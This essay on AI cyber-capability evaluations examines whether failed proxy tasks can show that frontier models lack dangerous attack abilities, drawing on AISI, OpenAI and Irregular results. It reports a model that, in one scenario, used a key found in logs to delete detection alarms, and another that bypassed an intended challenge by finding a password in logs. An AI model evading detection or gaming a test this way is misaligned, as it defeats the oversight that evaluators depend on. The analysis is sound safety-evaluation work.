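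#### Easier than a real network, with one exception

The range has no human defenders and no software that blocks intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The network is also small, and its designers made sure there was a way through. These conditions make a failure more convincing, because a model that can't finish unopposed is unlikely to do better against defenders. They also limit what a success shows, so AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it can attack well-defended ones.

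The range could be harder than some real targets because its attack is so long. At a careless company, an intruder might reach the customer database in five steps. A model that usually gets through 16 steps of the range might manage that easily, so its failure to finish the range wouldn't show that the company is safe. That failure supports an inability argument only for networks with at least as many obstacles as the range.

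AISI also capped each run on the range at 100 million tokens, which costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker with more money could let it continue.

### Whether models that finish can do every stage

Evaluators could test whether failing one step rules out completing the whole attack by starting models at each of the 32 steps separately and comparing the results with complete runs. A model that completed the whole attack but failed one of the steps in isolation would be a counterexample. AISI's posts on these models report how far the runs got, but not how the models did at each step alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that progress through the range doesn't show why a model stalled. The model may lack the skill for that step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

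AISI's single-skill tasks provide indirect evidence. Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert-level tasks 73% of the time in the April report. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5 on AISI's advanced suite. Both models finished the range even though they often failed expert tasks. This isn't a counterexample, because the tasks aren't steps of the range. But an evaluator who required 90% on them before worrying about whole attacks would have judged both models safe on this count.

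OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. It describes 15 practice attacks, one of which combines two of the others. One of those two easier attacks requires the model to keep in contact with a machine it has broken into, and the other requires it to gain greater control over a machine. All four models compared passed both, but three failed the combined attack in all 16 trials, so passing the easier attacks didn't guarantee passing the combined one. Only GPT-5.3-Codex passed it. No model passed the combined attack while failing an easier one, but a single model's success is almost no evidence about the miss rate.

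Two of OpenAI's other scenarios show how a model can complete an attack without the skill the evaluators meant to test. In one, the model was supposed to find a faulty encryption system and use it to get a password, but it found the password in system logs. After OpenAI closed this route, the model found the faulty encryption as well, so it had the skill but hadn't needed it.

In the other scenario, the model had to avoid detection. It set off too many alarms, then found a key in a log and used it to delete the alarms. When OpenAI fixed the log, the model could no longer pass, and OpenAI recorded a failure. Recording a failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model hides. But real companies make similar mistakes, as OpenAI acknowledged when it called the model's method realistic. An inability argument based only on the fixed scenario therefore doesn't cover companies whose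 logs still expose keys.

A model that fails a whole simulation may also still be capable of its later stages. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the part involving office computers, so its failure wasn't necessarily evidence that it couldn't attack the equipment. Evaluators could have tested that directly by starting the model after that part. An attacker could similarly use a different model for the first part. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on progress another had made.

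Single-skill scores can also miss a large improvement in whole attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, compares two OpenAI models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
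| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success on whole scenarios more than doubled, but evaluators who watched only the detection tasks would have seen no change. Astra never solved 2 of the 22 isolated tasks, and both must have been detection tasks because it always solved the other kinds. It still succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios. Those scenarios may not require the methods of hiding that it lacks. If so, failing the two tasks is weak evidence that a model can't carry out such attacks.

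Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the benchmark that the scenarios come from. It says that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to combine them, and concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the danger. The conclusion doesn't follow, because testing tasks separately hides a model's failure to combine them, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

### How much warning a failed test gives

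Developers also want to know how long they have before a later model can do the threat task. They can estimate this roughly from AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks, which AISI calculates much as METR does for its own tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured at 80% reliability.

If d is the doubling time, the warning is

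d × log₂(time for the threat task / time for the proxy).

Suppose the best model can only just complete a proxy task that takes an expert 1 hour, and the threat task takes an expert 16 hours. The gap is four doublings. At 8 months per doubling, that gives 32 months of warning, and at 4.7 months it gives about 19. A model that still fails the proxy should in principle be further from completing the threat task.

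The calculation assumes that the trend will continue and that tasks which take people longer are proportionally harder for models. Earlier examples showed that the second assumption is unreliable, and AISI says the same of its own tasks. It had timed experts on only a little over a third of them, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. The calculation also assumes that the model failed for lack of skill. If a faulty test caused the failure, the model may already be much closer to the threat than its score suggests.

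AISI's own results show that such a forecast can be badly wrong. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a time horizon of 16 minutes. The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours, which is 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. The formula therefore gives about 50 months of warning at the slower rate and 29 months at the faster one. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

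Three mismatches explain the difference. The formula forecasts when a model will succeed 80% of the time, but Mythos Preview finished only three of ten runs. The time horizon is based on 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas models on the range could use 40 times as many. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model for cyber attacks when it came out, so using it made the gap look too large. These explanations would not help a developer who had planned to have safeguards ready in 29 months. To estimate the warning time properly, evaluators have to use the attacker's budget and the success rate the attacker needs.

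Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exceeded both trends. With the low token limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tasks are too short to show the limits of these models' abilities, and AISI couldn't say whether the results mark a new, faster trend.

A developer can use the formula in reverse to choose a proxy. Suppose new safeguards take 12 months to build and the threat task takes 16 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a proxy that models start to pass a year before the threat task should take about 2 hours and 45 minutes. If the doubling time fell to 2 months, the proxy would have to take only 15 minutes. Developers who aren't sure how fast models are improving should therefore act when models pass a much shorter proxy than the one the latest trend suggests.

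The warning time is longer if the attacker needs a model whose weights are public. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI doesn't claim that open models will catch up with Mythos Preview equally fast.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's cyber levels show how quickly this kind of argument can stop working. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose a benchmark for each skill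 and said that excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

A model that fell short on any one of them could therefore count as below High. This is the strong condition discussed earlier for failing either of two suites. The evidence for it comes from human attackers, who may have needed consistency because they couldn't run thousands of attempts at once. An AI system might succeed less often but cause the same harm by making more attempts.

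In December 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High, and OpenAI later explained that the model hadn't been consistent enough. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds. On the benchmark for consistency, which covers flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from its predecessor's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about 3 runs in 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement on the practice attacks, from 8 of 15 to 12 of 15, was more convincing.

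OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but treated the model as High because it could no longer rule that out. The model still failed at least one hard test, CyScenarioBench, where Irregular reported that it solved none of the challenges. Seven months later, Astra succeeded on 59% of its attempts at that benchmark's scenarios.

In August, OpenAI only withdrew an argument that Astra lacked Critical-level cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September, OpenAI claimed that Astra had them, a claim that requires much stronger evidence than passing an easy proxy task.

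Cyber tests can provide that evidence because they can closely resemble real attacks. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in part of a common browser, although the evaluators had switched off one of the browser's main protections. An attacker could use the database flaw against real companies until someone fixed it, so exploiting it is direct evidence of a dangerous capability.

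The same test shows again how hard it is to predict what models will find easy.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the challenges the designers expected to be easy than on the hard ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A low score on the easy challenges would therefore have been weak evidence that a model would fail the hard ones.

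Astra solved none of the elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still placed Astra at Critical, so failing the elite challenges can't show that a model is below that level. It could at most support a narrower claim about the best-protected targets. RAND recommends testing models against active defenders, and AISI is adding defences to its ranges. These tests will better distinguish between strong models, but a model that fails them may still be able to attack the many companies that have no one watching for attacks.

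For Astra, OpenAI relies on safeguards rather than an inability argument. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to cyber security. Developers therefore have a reason to want tests that can still show that weaker models lack dangerous capabilities.

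Rule-out tests remain most useful for models whose weights a developer wants to publish, because anyone can remove safeguards from a published model. GLM-5.2, the most capable open model that AISI had tested by mid-2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from it and thinks the results probably slightly understate its abilities. Before using that failure to argue that the model is safe to publish, a developer would have to make that effort and also test the model on shorter attacks against less careful companies.
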